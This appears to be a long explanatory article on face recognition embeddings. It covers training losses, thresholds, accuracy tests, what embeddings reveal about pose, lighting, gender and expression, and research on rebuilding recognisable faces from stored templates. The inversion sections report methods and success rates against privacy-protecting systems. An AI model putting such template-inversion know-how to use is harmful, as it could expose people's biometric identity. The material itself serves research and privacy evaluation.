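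Some systems use the squared distance between the embeddings instead. For embeddings of length 1, this ranks pairs by similarity in the same order, because the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(a, b). The two pairs above have squared distances of 0.08 and 1.28. Schroff and colleagues showed a set of difficult pairs, with different poses and lighting, in which a limit of 1.1, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.45, sorted every pair correctly.

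### How training arranges the faces

This method works only if the training formula makes the angle between two embeddings depend mainly on who is in the photographs.

Schroff and colleagues trained on three photographs at a time: an anchor, a second photograph of the same person, and a photograph of someone else. Their formula, the triplet loss, is:

L = Σᵢ max(0, ‖f(aᵢ) − f(pᵢ)‖² − ‖f(aᵢ) − f(nᵢ)‖² + α)

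L is the total error that training is meant to reduce, summed over all the triplets, numbered i. In each triplet, aᵢ is the anchor, pᵢ (for "positive") is the other photograph of the same person, and nᵢ (for "negative") is the photograph of someone else. The function f turns a photograph into its embedding, and ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two embeddings. Schroff and colleagues set the margin, α, to 0.2. A triplet's error is zero when the squared distance from the anchor to the negative exceeds the squared distance from the anchor to the positive by at least α.

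If the three embeddings in the example above formed a triplet, the formula would give 0.08 − 1.28 + 0.2 = −1.0, which max turns into 0, so the network would learn nothing from it. Most random triplets soon become this easy, so Schroff and colleagues had to pick strangers who resembled the anchor. If the stranger's squared distance from the anchor were only 0.2, the error would be 0.08 and the weights would change.

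Always picking the most similar stranger caused a different problem, because the network could collapse early in training and give the same output for every face. Collapsing can lower the error, since a triplet has an error of 0.2 when all the distances are zero and more than 0.2 when the stranger is closer than the matching photograph. Schroff and colleagues avoided the collapse by choosing strangers who were already farther away than the matching photograph, but by less than the margin.

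Deng and colleagues objected that the number of possible triplets explodes as the training set grows, and that finding useful ones is difficult. ArcFace instead compares each photograph with one reference direction for every person in the training set. Schroff and colleagues had criticised earlier networks of this general kind because they were trained to name known people, so that one could only hope their embeddings would work for others. ArcFace's answer is to make the naming task harder than it needs to be. For one photograph, the error is:

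L = −ln( A / (A + B) )

A = exp(s · cos(θᵧ + m))

B = the sum of exp(s · cos θⱼ) over every person j other than y

Here y is the person in the photograph. θᵧ is the angle between the photograph's embedding and y's reference direction, and θⱼ is the angle between the embedding and the reference direction of another person, j. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and ln is the natural logarithm. A / (A + B) is the probability the system assigns to the right person. Training reduces the average of L over all the photographs.

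The margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The formula adds it to the angle between the embedding and the right person's direction, so the embedding counts as farther from that direction than it is. Suppose there are only two people in the training set, and a photograph's embedding is 30 degrees from the right person's direction and 50 degrees from the wrong one's. Without the margin, the error would be less than a millionth, and training would hardly move the embedding. With the margin, the right person's angle counts as almost 59 degrees, so the wrong person appears closer and the error rises to about 7.8. To get the error near zero, the network has to make the real gap between the two angles larger than 29 degrees.

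The cosines are multiplied by the constant s, which is 64, because their range of −1 to 1 is too narrow for choosing among 85,000 people. Without this scaling or the margin, an embedding that pointed in exactly the same direction as the right person's vector, and at right angles to everyone else's, would give that person a probability of only about 0.00003. Multiplying the cosines by 64 raises this to almost 1.

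Deng and colleagues tried margins from 0.4 to 0.55, and accuracy on each of three tests varied by less than half a percentage point, so the exact value isn't critical. They also found ArcFace more effective than a triplet loss with a margin on the angle. Both formulas allow photographs of the same person to have somewhat different embeddings, so an embedding can also keep information such as head position.

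### Comparing people the network has never seen

The training set for the office's network almost certainly contained no photographs of the office's staff. The network will still produce embeddings for them, but these are useful only if it also separates people it wasn't trained on.

There is good reason to expect the network to work for people outside its training set. It has to use the same weights for all 85,000 people in that set, each photographed under many conditions. Properties that distinguish so many people, and stay the same when the light or the camera changes, are likely to vary among other people too. A new employee doesn't need a reference direction of her own because her template serves the same purpose. The network should map her next photograph close to that template and other people's photographs farther away.

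The formulas don't guarantee this, so researchers check it. Schroff and colleagues set aside around a million photographs of people who weren't in the training set and measured errors on pairs of these photographs. Deng and colleagues removed from the training data anyone who also appeared in a test.

In a more controlled experiment, Hill and colleagues took a network trained on 5.7 million everyday photographs of 58,020 people and tested it on computer-generated pictures made from laser scans of 140 heads. They rendered each head from five angles, ranging from the front to 60 degrees to the side, and in two kinds of light. The network separated the 140 people almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that it can tell new people apart despite changes in angle and light. However, every picture of a person came from the same scan, so the experiment didn't test changes in age, expression or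 facial hair.

A network may do worse on a group if few of its members were in the training set, because the network has had little training in telling them apart. NIST gives such under-representation as one possible reason why an algorithm's similarity scores are higher or lower for one group than for another.

### Where to put the threshold

Real scores are much less clearly separated than 0.96 and 0.36. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) measured ArcFace's cosine similarities on CFP, a dataset with photographs of 500 celebrities. Pairs showing the same person scored 0.49 ± 0.17 (mean ± standard deviation), while 60,000 random pairs showing different people scored 0.08 ± 0.12.

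An average score of 0.49 corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees, so two photographs of the same woman typically give embeddings that point in quite different directions. They are close only in comparison with the embeddings of strangers, whose average of 0.08 corresponds to about 85 degrees. A score of 0.36, which two different people had in the three-number example, would be fairly ordinary for two photographs of the same celebrity.

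Because the two sets of scores overlap, any threshold leads to two kinds of mistakes. In a false match, the system accepts photographs of two different people as the same person. In a false non-match, it fails to match two photographs of one person. For a threshold t, the rates are:

false match rate = different-person pairs that score t or more / all different-person pairs

false non-match rate = same-person pairs that score below t / all same-person pairs

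Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. If the CFP scores followed bell curves with the averages and standard deviations that Rubab and colleagues report, the rates would be roughly as follows:

| Threshold | False non-match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.02% |

These numbers illustrate the trade-off and are probably too pessimistic. If scores followed bell curves, as assumed here, even the best threshold would sort only about 92 percent of pairs correctly when half the pairs showed the same person. Deng and colleagues reported 95.56 percent on a test taken from CFP, with a smaller network and a different choice of pairs. Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at the extremes, so testers count errors on very large numbers of pairs instead of calculating them from averages.

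The two kinds of mistakes tend to have different causes. According to NIST, false non-matches depend strongly on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can leave a dark-skinned person underexposed or a fair-skinned person overexposed, and a camera that isn't adjusted for very tall or short people will photograph them at an odd angle. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, mainly because the two people look alike.

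Hill and colleagues showed the effect of resemblance by morphing the scanned heads. When they exaggerated what was distinctive about each face, the network became more accurate. The similarity scores for different people fell, while the scores for the same person hardly changed on average. When they blended the faces most of the way towards the average face, the network started to group pictures of different people together.

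A threshold that works for one network may be useless for another, because each network produces its own range of scores. In its comparison of false matches across groups, NIST therefore sets each algorithm's threshold separately, so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003 (three in 100,000). The pairs in that test are people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are harder to tell apart than people picked at random.

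A low false match rate can still be too high for searching a large database. If the rate is one in a million, and the system compares a photograph of someone who isn't in the database with 12 million templates, it will produce 12 false matches on average. With 1,000 templates, only about one search in a thousand would produce a false match. False matches are more common if the people in the database resemble the person in the photograph. An operator with a large database therefore needs a stricter threshold, which makes the system miss more of the people who are in it.

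### How accurate are current systems?

NIST had tested more than 350 one-to-one algorithms by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. A new algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked 112th at comparing border photographs with one another. With a threshold strict enough to accept only one in a million pairs of different people (a false match rate of 0.000001), it missed about 11 in every 1,000 pairs that showed the same person (a false non-match rate of 0.0108). Current software can do better, since 111 algorithms ranked higher. The most accurate algorithms came from QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics.

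The best systems were already very accurate at one-to-many searches some years earlier. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in February 2023 that an algorithm from the French company Idemia was correct 99.88 percent of the time in a test with 12 million mugshots. In August 2026, the company, now called IDEMIA Public Security (2026), again announced top results in NIST's one-to-many test. That is the vendor's own account, and a high rank alone is weak evidence of how often the software fails.

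Small error rates add up when a system handles many people. In an older study, NIST simulated airport boarding with 420 passengers per flight and one stored picture of each. The most accurate of the 29 algorithms recognised every passenger on at most 428 of 567 flights, so it missed at least one person on about a quarter of them.

Accuracy depends as much on the photographs as on the algorithm. Mugshots and border photographs show people standing still and facing the camera, while people in street-camera footage may be moving or looking away. Even in its own one-to-many test, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often came first on the list but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. Algorithms have improved since, but it is still sensible to have a human decide when the photograph is poor.

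### Eigenfaces, an older method that used pictures

Before deep networks took over, one influential method did compare faces with the help of something that looks like a set of pictures. It starts with a collection of aligned photographs, each treated as a long list of brightness values, and calculates their average. It then uses a standard statistical technique, principal components analysis, to find the patterns of brightness that account for most of the differences among the photographs. Each pattern has one number per pixel, so a computer can display it as an image, and it looks like a blurry, ghostly face. These are the eigenfaces. The method approximates a new photograph x as the average face plus a certain amount of each eigenface:

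x ≈ μ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₖuₖ

μ is the average face, the u's are the k eigenfaces, and the c's are the amounts. An amount can be negative, in which case the method subtracts that eigenface. To compare two photographs, the system compares their lists of amounts.

The eigenfaces stay the same for every photograph, like a network's weights, while the amounts differ for each photograph, like an embedding. So an eigenface system does contain face-like pictures, but they are general patterns that don't usually show any one person. It stores information about a particular woman as a short list of amounts, none of which is a picture or corresponds to a place in one.

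The method's weakness is that principal components analysis finds the largest differences in brightness, regardless of who is in the photographs. Imagine a picture with just two pixels, one for each cheek. In even light, Anna's picture is (0.6, 0.6) and Maria's is (0.5, 0.5). When a lamp shines from the left, Anna's becomes (0.9, 0.3). Anna's two pictures are 0.42 apart, while Anna's and Maria's pictures in even light are only 0.14 apart. Any distance threshold that matches Anna's two pictures therefore also matches Anna with Maria. Eigenfaces preserve the largest differences, so the same problem arises when comparing the amounts of each eigenface.

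Turning the head is even harder to handle, because the nose and eyes move to different pixels. Adding and subtracting fixed pictures can make a nose fade out in one place and appear in another, but this gives no simple way to record that it's the same nose. Hill and colleagues point out that methods that apply principal components analysis to images work only when the stored photograph and the new one were taken under similar conditions. People have similar but milder trouble with strangers' faces, which they recognise less well when the angle or light has changed.

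A face network avoids much of this problem because its training uses people's identities. When a change of light moves a photograph of Anna closer to Maria's, the training error is large, and the network has many layers of calculation that can be adjusted to reduce it. But eigenfaces are convenient for redrawing a face. Anyone who has them and a person's list of amounts can produce an approximate picture by multiplying and adding. A face embedding has no matching set of pictures to add up, so turning it back into a face requires another method.

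## What does a face embedding keep from the photograph?

Training rewards a face network for giving all photographs of the same person nearly the same embedding, regardless of lighting or head angle, but it doesn't completely remove this information. A simple calculation on the embedding gives the head angle to within a few degrees, and other calculations give the lighting and some information about expression.

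Researchers have also found information about gender in embeddings. This is less surprising than finding head angle and lighting, which don't help to identify anyone. A person's gender rarely changes between photographs and helps to distinguish them from about half the people in the training set, so training doesn't push the network to discard it.

### Reading head angle and lighting from an embedding

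The usual way to find out what an embedding keeps is to train a probe, a simple classifier or formula that predicts some property of the photograph from the embedding alone. For the angle of the head, the probe can be a weighted sum:

angle ≈ b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₅₁₂e₅₁₂

The e's are the 512 numbers of the embedding. The w's and b belong to the probe. The researcher fits them to photographs in which the angle is known, while keeping the face network's weights fixed. Since the probe can only multiply and add, its success shows that the embedding contains the angle in an easily readable form.

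Hill and colleagues trained probes on embeddings of their 1,400 computer-generated pictures of scanned heads, and tested each probe on heads it hadn't been trained on. The predicted angle was off by 6.34 degrees on average. The true angles were 0, 20, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, so always guessing 30 would have been off by 17 on average. The probes got the lighting right for 95.21 percent of the pictures and the gender for 98.21 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A second, smaller network with embeddings of 320 numbers gave similar results, with an average error of 7.28 degrees for angle and accuracies of 97.44 percent for lighting and 90.98 percent for gender.

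Because pictures made from laser scans are much tidier than ordinary photographs, *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020) used about 22,000 everyday images of 3,531 people. Its 101-layer network was trained on the same 5.7 million images as Hill's network. Probes predicted the angle with an average error of 7.35 degrees and the gender correctly for 91.1 percent of the images, compared with 57 percent for always answering "male".

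### How one space holds both the person and the photograph

Hill and colleagues drew a flat map of the 1,400 embeddings with t-SNE, a method that tries to place similar embeddings close together. The map had roughly two regions, one for men and one for women. Within each region, each person's pictures formed a cluster, which split into two groups by lighting. Within each group, the pictures were ordered by head angle.

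On this map, light and angle change the embedding, but less than a change of person does. But a flat map can't preserve all the distances in a 512-dimensional space, so the gaps on it are only a rough guide.

Hill and colleagues' morphed heads give better evidence about the relative sizes of these effects. To make them, the researchers described each head by how its shape and colouring differed from those of the average head, and then multiplied the differences by a strength s:

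new head = average head + s × (original head − average head)

A strength of 1.25 gives a caricature, and 0.25 gives a face close to the average. With five strengths, they had 7,000 pictures. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random pair of pictures of the same person scores higher than a random pair of pictures of different people. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. They only compared people of the same gender, so that gender couldn't help tell them apart.

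| Strength | AUC, main network | AUC, smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.735 | 0.673 |
| 0.50 | 0.979 | 0.911 |
| 0.75 | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 1.25 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Where the weakest faces of several people were grouped together on the map, the pictures in each group all had the same gender, lighting and head angle. So once the differences between people became small enough, the differences between photographs determined which embeddings were close together. Caricatures, by contrast, lay near the centre of each person's cluster, where lighting and angle made less difference.

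### Expression

Psychologists long assumed that the brain recognises faces and expressions along separate pathways, each discarding what the other needs. In *Challenging the Classical View*, Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network trained on identity discards expression. They trained a small network on 28,709 grey pictures of 1,503 celebrities, each 48 by 48 pixels. Then they froze its weights and trained probes to recognise seven expressions, such as fear and happiness, in photographs of 70 other people. They trained the probes on two head angles and tested them on a third.

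A probe on the network's last block of layers got 44.37 percent of the expressions right, compared with about 14 percent for guessing and 20.40 percent for a probe on the pixels. An untrained network of the same design gave 16.51 percent. The same design trained on pictures of land, with no faces, gave 33.0 percent, so part of the benefit of training comes from learning about pictures in general.

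Accuracy was only 17.61 percent at the first layer of the identity network, and most of the increase came in the last block. Later layers can put information about a smile into a form that a simple probe can read, but they can't add information that wasn't in the pixels.

Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the network does this because identity and expression are mixed together in the pixels. The shape of a mouth in a photograph depends on whose mouth it is and whether she is smiling, so a network that works out one has partly worked out the other. In support, they found that the directions in activation space that best separated people and those that best separated expressions became closer to perpendicular from layer to layer. This also happened to a lesser degree in the land network.

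The reverse experiment fits the theory less well. A probe identified 20.2 percent of the new people using a network trained on expressions, but 29.6 percent using the land network, so learning about expressions evidently gave no special help in identifying people.

The main experiment was also small. The identity network correctly identified the person in only 26.5 percent of its test photographs, and the probes were trained and tested on the same 70 people. The experiment doesn't show how well someone could read a stranger's expression from a commercial system's embedding, although Schwartz and colleagues cite similar findings for the top layers of two larger networks.

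### The spacing of eyes, nose and mouth

An embedding has no spatial layout, but it can still record how a face's features are arranged. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) edited photographs of 48 women. To change the configuration, they moved the eyes closer together or farther apart, or moved the mouth up or down. To change the features, they replaced the eyes or the mouth with another woman's. They then compared opposite versions of each face, such as one with close-set eyes and one with wide-set eyes.

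Strehle and colleagues found that moving facial features and replacing them both changed the embeddings in the two face networks they tested. Moving features had a larger effect, especially when the mouth moved, but it had also changed the pixels more. They therefore calculated the same measure, 1 minus the cosine similarity, for the raw pictures. Replacing features changed the embeddings about as much as the pixels, but moving them changed the embeddings clearly more, which suggests that the networks amplify changes in spacing.

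This doesn't show that spacing matters more to a face network than the features themselves, because the researchers judged by eye how far to move the features, and different replacement mouths could have changed the comparison. But the result contrasts with findings on object classifiers, which tend to rely more on surface texture than on overall shape. Strehle and colleagues think the difference comes from the task. Almost every face has two eyes above a nose and a mouth, so small differences in spacing help a network distinguish similar people.

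### How identity is spread over the units

It would be natural to expect some of the 512 numbers to record identity and others to record the angle of the head. A small example shows why this needn't be so. Suppose an embedding has three numbers:

- Anna, facing the camera: (0.8, 0.6, 0.1)
- Anna, in profile: (0.8, 0.6, −0.1)
- Maria, facing the camera: (0.6, −0.8, 0.1)
- Maria, in profile: (0.6, −0.8, −0.1)

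The first two numbers identify the woman, and the third gives the position of her head. Anna's two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while the embeddings of Anna and Maria facing the camera have a similarity of 0.01. The third number is too small to disrupt the matching, but anyone can read the head position from it.

If we replace the first and third numbers with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, all the cosine similarities stay the same. But the first number is now 0.49 both for Anna in profile and for Maria facing the camera, so we can't tell the woman or the angle from that number alone. The embedding still encodes head position, since the first number exceeds the third whenever the woman faces the camera, but it does so along a direction that involves two units.

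Parde and colleagues found this kind of mixing in a real face network. On average, differences between people accounted for 69.1 percent of the variation in a unit's activation, well above the 16 percent or so that random activations would give with so many people and so few images of each. Gender accounted for 0.45 percent and head angle for 0.20 percent. Every unit helped to separate people, and none specialised in gender or angle.

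With a random selection of just 16 of the embedding's 512 units, the AUC for identity was still 0.95. The AUC fell to 0.80 with four units and 0.72 with two. The units' activations were almost uncorrelated, so each one added new information about who was in the picture. The probe for head angle needed nearly half the units to be accurate, because it had to combine weak information from many of them. With 32 units, it did no better than chance.

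Parde and colleagues used principal components analysis, the technique behind eigenfaces, to find which directions in the embeddings carried the information. It produced 512 new directions, ordered from most to least by how much the embeddings varied along them. Identity was mostly in the first 150 or so, gender mainly between 150 and 200, and head angle beyond 200. Each original unit overlapped about equally with all of these directions. Because embeddings vary little along the later directions, head angle has little influence on whether two photographs match.

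*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes more specialised units in another face network, VGG-16. The researchers showed the network ten photographs each of 50 celebrities. Some units responded strongly to just one person, which they call exemplar-based coding. Others responded to several people. In the two layers before the output, about 25 and 37 percent of these units responded to people who were close together on a map of the embedding space, which the researchers call region-based coding. They distinguish this from axis-based coding, in which a unit's activation reflects a face's position along some direction in the space.

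Even the exemplar units weren't essential. Removing all of them throughout the network reduced accuracy about as much as removing a random 10 percent of all units. Removing the units for several people as well reduced it about as much as removing a random 30 percent.

Parde and colleagues warn against describing a unit as tuned to the person who activates it most. If a unit gives a high value for Anna and a low one for Maria, the low value also helps identify Maria. The two accounts are compatible, because a unit can respond most to one region of the space and still provide some information about faces elsewhere. The layers Wang and colleagues examined have 4,096 units each and replace negative sums with zero, which may help a unit stay inactive for most faces.

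### Why training leaves the information in place

ArcFace's formula puts little pressure on the network to remove the remaining differences between photographs. Suppose a woman's embedding is 30 degrees from her own reference direction, about the average after training, and at least 80 degrees from everyone else's. The error is then only about 0.00002, even with 85,000 people and the extra margin. Moving the embedding closer to her reference direction would barely reduce the error, so differences due to light or head angle can remain.

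A network can also make identity easy to read without destroying information. In the example with Anna and Maria, swapping three numbers for a different mixture lost nothing, because the calculation can be undone. Within limits, layers that stretch and fold the space can also move all of a person's photographs into one region and keep them apart within it. Hill and colleagues likewise point out that going from pictures to categories need not lose information. Compressing a photograph to 512 numbers does lose a great deal, but a head angle is a single number and takes up very little of the available space.

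Information that a probe can read may still have little effect on the system's decisions. In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) found that six commercial face networks still matched some pairs of photographs after one had been changed to make the person appear to be a different sex or race.

### Which properties shape the space most

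Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, looked at many more properties, in five face networks that included versions of FaceNet and ArcFace. They used photographs of 1,965 celebrities with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, such as "male", "bald" and "smiling". For each attribute, they compared the distances between people with the same label and the distances between people with different labels:

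D = the largest value of |S(d) − T(d)| over all distances d

S(d) is the share of same-label pairs that are at most d apart, and T(d) is the same share for different-label pairs. D is 0 if the attribute makes no difference to the distances, and 1 if the two sets of distances don't overlap.

Most attributes had a detectable effect, but D was well below 1 for all of them. No attribute divided the faces into distinct clusters the way identity does, so two-dimensional maps with a male half and a female half probably exaggerate the separation. The attributes with the largest effects tended to be those that stay the same across a person's photographs. For example, being male had more influence than smiling. Training on identity would be expected to produce this pattern, although the training formulas allow any arrangement that keeps different people far enough apart, whether or not similar people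 are near each other.

Leroy and colleagues then looked at the variation within one person's photographs. They used an image generator to change one property of an artificial face at a time, such as its age or the lighting, and recorded the direction in which the embedding moved. Their measure, the invariance energy, compares these directions for neighbouring embeddings of the same person:

E = average of (1 − cos φ)

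φ is the angle between the two directions. The energy E is 0 if ageing a face always moves its embedding in the same direction, and around 1 if the directions are unrelated. Leroy and colleagues interpret a high E as a sign that the network has learned to ignore the property. When they trained networks further on pictures that varied in just one property, E for that property rose more than it did after training on pictures that varied in any other property.

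In the three networks they tested this way, the energy was highest for contrast and lighting and lowest for head angle and age. The low value for head angle fits the success of the probes, because a weighted sum works best when a property always moves the embedding in the same direction. The high value for lighting is compatible with Hill and colleagues' 95 percent, because their probe only had to tell a spotlight from even light. The energy also doesn't measure how far an embedding moves. A property with a high energy could still be in the embedding in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum.

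### Training an embedding to drop a property

Engineers can try to remove a property from the embedding deliberately. In *The Good, the Better, and the Best*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) attached extra classifiers to a face network during training, each trained to predict certain attributes from the embedding. For attributes they wanted to remove, they reversed the error signal before it reached the face network. Training then adjusted the classifier to improve its predictions and the face network to make them worse.

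Without training to predict or suppress any attributes, the network averaged 84.13 percent on several face-matching tests. Training it to predict attributes of the eyes, nose and mouth raised the average to 84.66 percent. Also suppressing hats and earrings raised it to 84.74 percent, a further gain too small to mean much. Suppressing hair instead of hats and earrings lowered the average to 84.04 percent.

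Dias and colleagues investigated why hair mattered by training a classifier to decide, from attribute labels alone, whether two photographs showed the same person. It was right 85.31 percent of the time with all 19 attributes and 79.81 percent with only the hair labels. People's hair evidently stays similar enough across the photographs in this collection to help identify them, even though hair can change. The features a network learns to treat as part of a person's identity therefore depend on how much those features vary across the person's training photographs.

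Dias and colleagues report matching accuracy, but not whether a new probe could still find the suppressed attributes. The reversed signal only makes those attributes harder to predict for the classifier used in training, so a different classifier might still detect a hat.

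## Can a face be rebuilt from its embedding?

Researchers can generate a realistic face from an embedding alone, and other face networks often match the image to the right person. The image isn't a copy of the original photograph, though. Probes can recover head angle and some other properties from an embedding, but the image's skin texture, hair and background have to come from somewhere else.

### How inversion works

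A researcher can train a decoder to turn face embeddings back into pictures, as others have done with the activations of general vision networks. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) did this for FaceNet in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*. Their network, NbNet, starts with the embedding and calculates larger and larger grids until it produces a picture, roughly the reverse of what a face network does.

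NbNet produced blurry faces, which Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025) attribute in *CLIP-FTI* to the lack of a strong image generator. NbNet had to learn to generate faces from scratch, and its training error was partly based on how much each pixel differed from the original. As with other decoders, training on pixel errors favours a blurred average of the faces that fit the embedding.

Later methods start with a generator that can already draw sharp faces, such as StyleGAN, which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture of someone who doesn't exist. The researcher leaves the generator unchanged and trains only a small model that turns an embedding into a list of numbers from which the generator draws a similar face. A program can also search for a suitable list by trial and adjustment, but this is so slow that one team tested its search on only 20 faces, according to *Face Reconstruction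 from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2024).

Newer methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues used Arc2Face, a diffusion model that other researchers had adapted with 42 million face images to generate faces from one network's embeddings. To use it with another network's embeddings, they added a single layer of weights that converts them into the kind Arc2Face accepts.

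They compared this with older methods on three collections of photographs. MOBIO contains pictures of 150 people taken with mobile devices, LFW has pictures of 5,749 people from the internet, and AgeDB shows 568 famous people at different ages. For each drawn face, they checked whether ArcFace matched it to the template it came from, with a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000. The match rates were:

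| Method | MOBIO | LFW | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NbNet, best version | 49.05% | 61.66% | 13.18% |
| StyleGAN with a translator (2023) | 81.90% | 77.13% | 48.57% |
| Convolutional network without a ready-made generator (2023) | 95.71% | 90.67% | 58.07% |
| Arc2Face with a translator | 100.0% | 95.71% | 86.42% |

Sharper pictures don't always match better. The convolutional method from 2023 produces unrealistic, low-resolution faces, but they matched better than the StyleGAN method's on all three collections, so a picture can look poor to a person and still contain what a face network responds to.

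### How often do other face networks accept the drawing?

A rebuilt face might match the original embedding only because it exploits a quirk of the network that produced the embedding. Researchers test the rebuilt face on other networks to rule this out.

Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, trained a small model to convert embeddings from a face network called IRSE50 into input for a diffusion model that draws portraits. They then computed IRSE50 embeddings for 1,000 photographs of people who weren't in the training images, and the diffusion model drew five faces from each embedding. They tested the drawn faces with four other networks, each with a threshold that accepts 1 percent of pairs of different people as the same person.

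The network that Chen and colleagues designed for phones accepted 99.2 percent of the drawn faces. ElasticFace accepted 93.8 percent, ArcFace 76.1 percent and GhostFaceNet 65.7 percent, for an average of 83.7 percent across the four. When Han and colleagues gave the embeddings to the diffusion model without translating them, the average was 7.5 percent, so portraits that didn't use the embedding properly rarely passed.

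The 83.7 percent average is for one network, one collection of photographs and a lenient threshold. Fewer of the drawn faces would pass at the threshold in NIST's border-photograph test, which allowed one false match in a million. The average was 77.2 percent for embeddings from a second ordinary network, and 63.3 percent for IRSE50 again but with 500 low-resolution photographs from LFW.

Han and colleagues also tested four face networks that disguise the photograph to protect people's privacy. The disguise gave little protection against inversion, since the averages were still between 67.6 and 84.4 percent. A network that matches faces well has to produce embeddings that distinguish people, even if it disguises the photograph first.

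Changing the embedding itself worked better. One method transforms each person's embedding using a formula with settings specific to that person. It reduced the average from 83.1 percent to about 20 percent, although the phone network still accepted half of the drawn faces. Han and colleagues set up another method to scramble everyone's embeddings in the same way, and it reduced the average only to about 66 percent.

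A face can be rebuilt from only part of its embedding. When the translator received less than 30 percent of the numbers, ArcFace still accepted 32.5 percent of the drawn faces. This fits Parde and colleagues' finding that identity is spread over all the units, so a small selection of them is enough to tell most people apart.

### Matching the photograph or the person

Researchers can compare a rebuilt face with the photograph its embedding came from (a Type-I comparison) or with another photograph of the same person (Type-II). A Type-II match is harder to get because the embedding also reflects lighting, head angle and age, which differ from photograph to photograph.

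For example, suppose two faces match when their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, which means they are at most 60 degrees apart. Two photographs of a woman have embeddings 50 degrees apart, so they match. A face rebuilt from the first photograph's embedding has an embedding 40 degrees from the original, so it matches the first photograph too. But if the two differences are unrelated, and so at right angles to each other, the similarity between the rebuilt face and the second photograph is cos 50° × cos 40°, or about 0.49, which is too low to match.

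Shen, Gan and Xia (2026), in *LBFTI*, measured both kinds of match. Their method first draws the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin separately, and then combines them into a complete face. They used ArcFace embeddings and a false accept rate of 0.1 percent:

| Collection | Match with the original photograph | Match with another photograph |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | 99.92% | 95.09% |
| AgeDB | 99.07% | 32.99% |

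AgeDB is harder because a person's photographs can be up to about 50 years apart, but the age gap alone probably doesn't explain the drop to 33 percent. In Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues' tests, ArcFace matched 98.07 percent of the real AgeDB pairs at the same false match rate. If the two teams' pairs were similarly difficult, the drawn faces had lost much of what ArcFace uses to recognise someone decades later.

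Han and colleagues don't specify which kind of match they counted, so their 83.7 percent doesn't show how often a drawn face would match a new photograph of the person.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the drawn faces. Participants in an online survey saw a drawn face and four photographs, and had to pick the original. In 156 valid questionnaires, they were right 91.79 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. But the three wrong photographs were chosen at random, so a participant could often have ruled them out by sex, age or hair.

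### What a single linear map can recover

Rubab and colleagues used a much simpler translation and got three different things out of the same kind of embedding. They took photographs for which they had both a face embedding a and an embedding c from a general network such as CLIP. They then fitted this formula:

c ≈ (a − μₐ)W + μ꜀

μₐ and μ꜀ are the average embeddings from the two networks, and W is a table of weights chosen to make the squared error as small as possible. The fitting uses no names or descriptions, and W stays the same for every face afterwards. As Rubab and colleagues point out, the map therefore "adds no information about the person".

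They tested four face networks, two convolutional and two transformers. In each task, they compared the translated embeddings with the general network's own embeddings of the same photographs, which give a rough upper limit on performance, and with embeddings put through a random table of weights, which give the performance expected by chance.

The first task was to search a collection of face embeddings with words. CLIP gives similar embeddings to a picture and a caption that fits it, so a program can rank translated face embeddings by their similarity to a phrase like "a smiling young woman with blond hair". Rubab and colleagues scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means every face that fits the description ranks above every face that doesn't. On a collection of celebrity photographs, the translated embeddings scored 0.46 to 0.56, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for the general networks'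 own embeddings and about 0.20 for the random ones.

On another collection, whose descriptions covered only age, gender and ethnicity, some translated embeddings scored slightly higher than the general network's own embeddings. Rubab and colleagues suggest this is because a face embedding leaves out much of the background, which can mislead a general network.

For the drawing task, they gave the translated embeddings to two ready-made, general-purpose diffusion models. They tested this on 1,500 photographs of 150 celebrities whose pictures they hadn't used to fit W. CLIP then labelled seven attributes in each original photograph and its drawing: gender, age band, glasses, beard, expression, hair shade and baldness. The labels agreed 76 to 83 percent of the time.

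Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because drawings unrelated to the person still agreed on 58 to 63 percent of the attributes. But even drawings from the general networks' own embeddings agreed on only 83 to 87 percent. The translated embeddings therefore closed 70 to 86 percent of the gap between chance and the best these diffusion models could do.

The drawings largely failed to preserve the person's identity. Their ArcFace similarity to the originals averaged between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.49 for two real photographs of the same celebrity and 0.08 for strangers. Scores from a second face network were slightly higher, up to 0.15. The typical drawing shows someone of the right gender and roughly the right age, with similar hair, but a face network would not match it to the original person.

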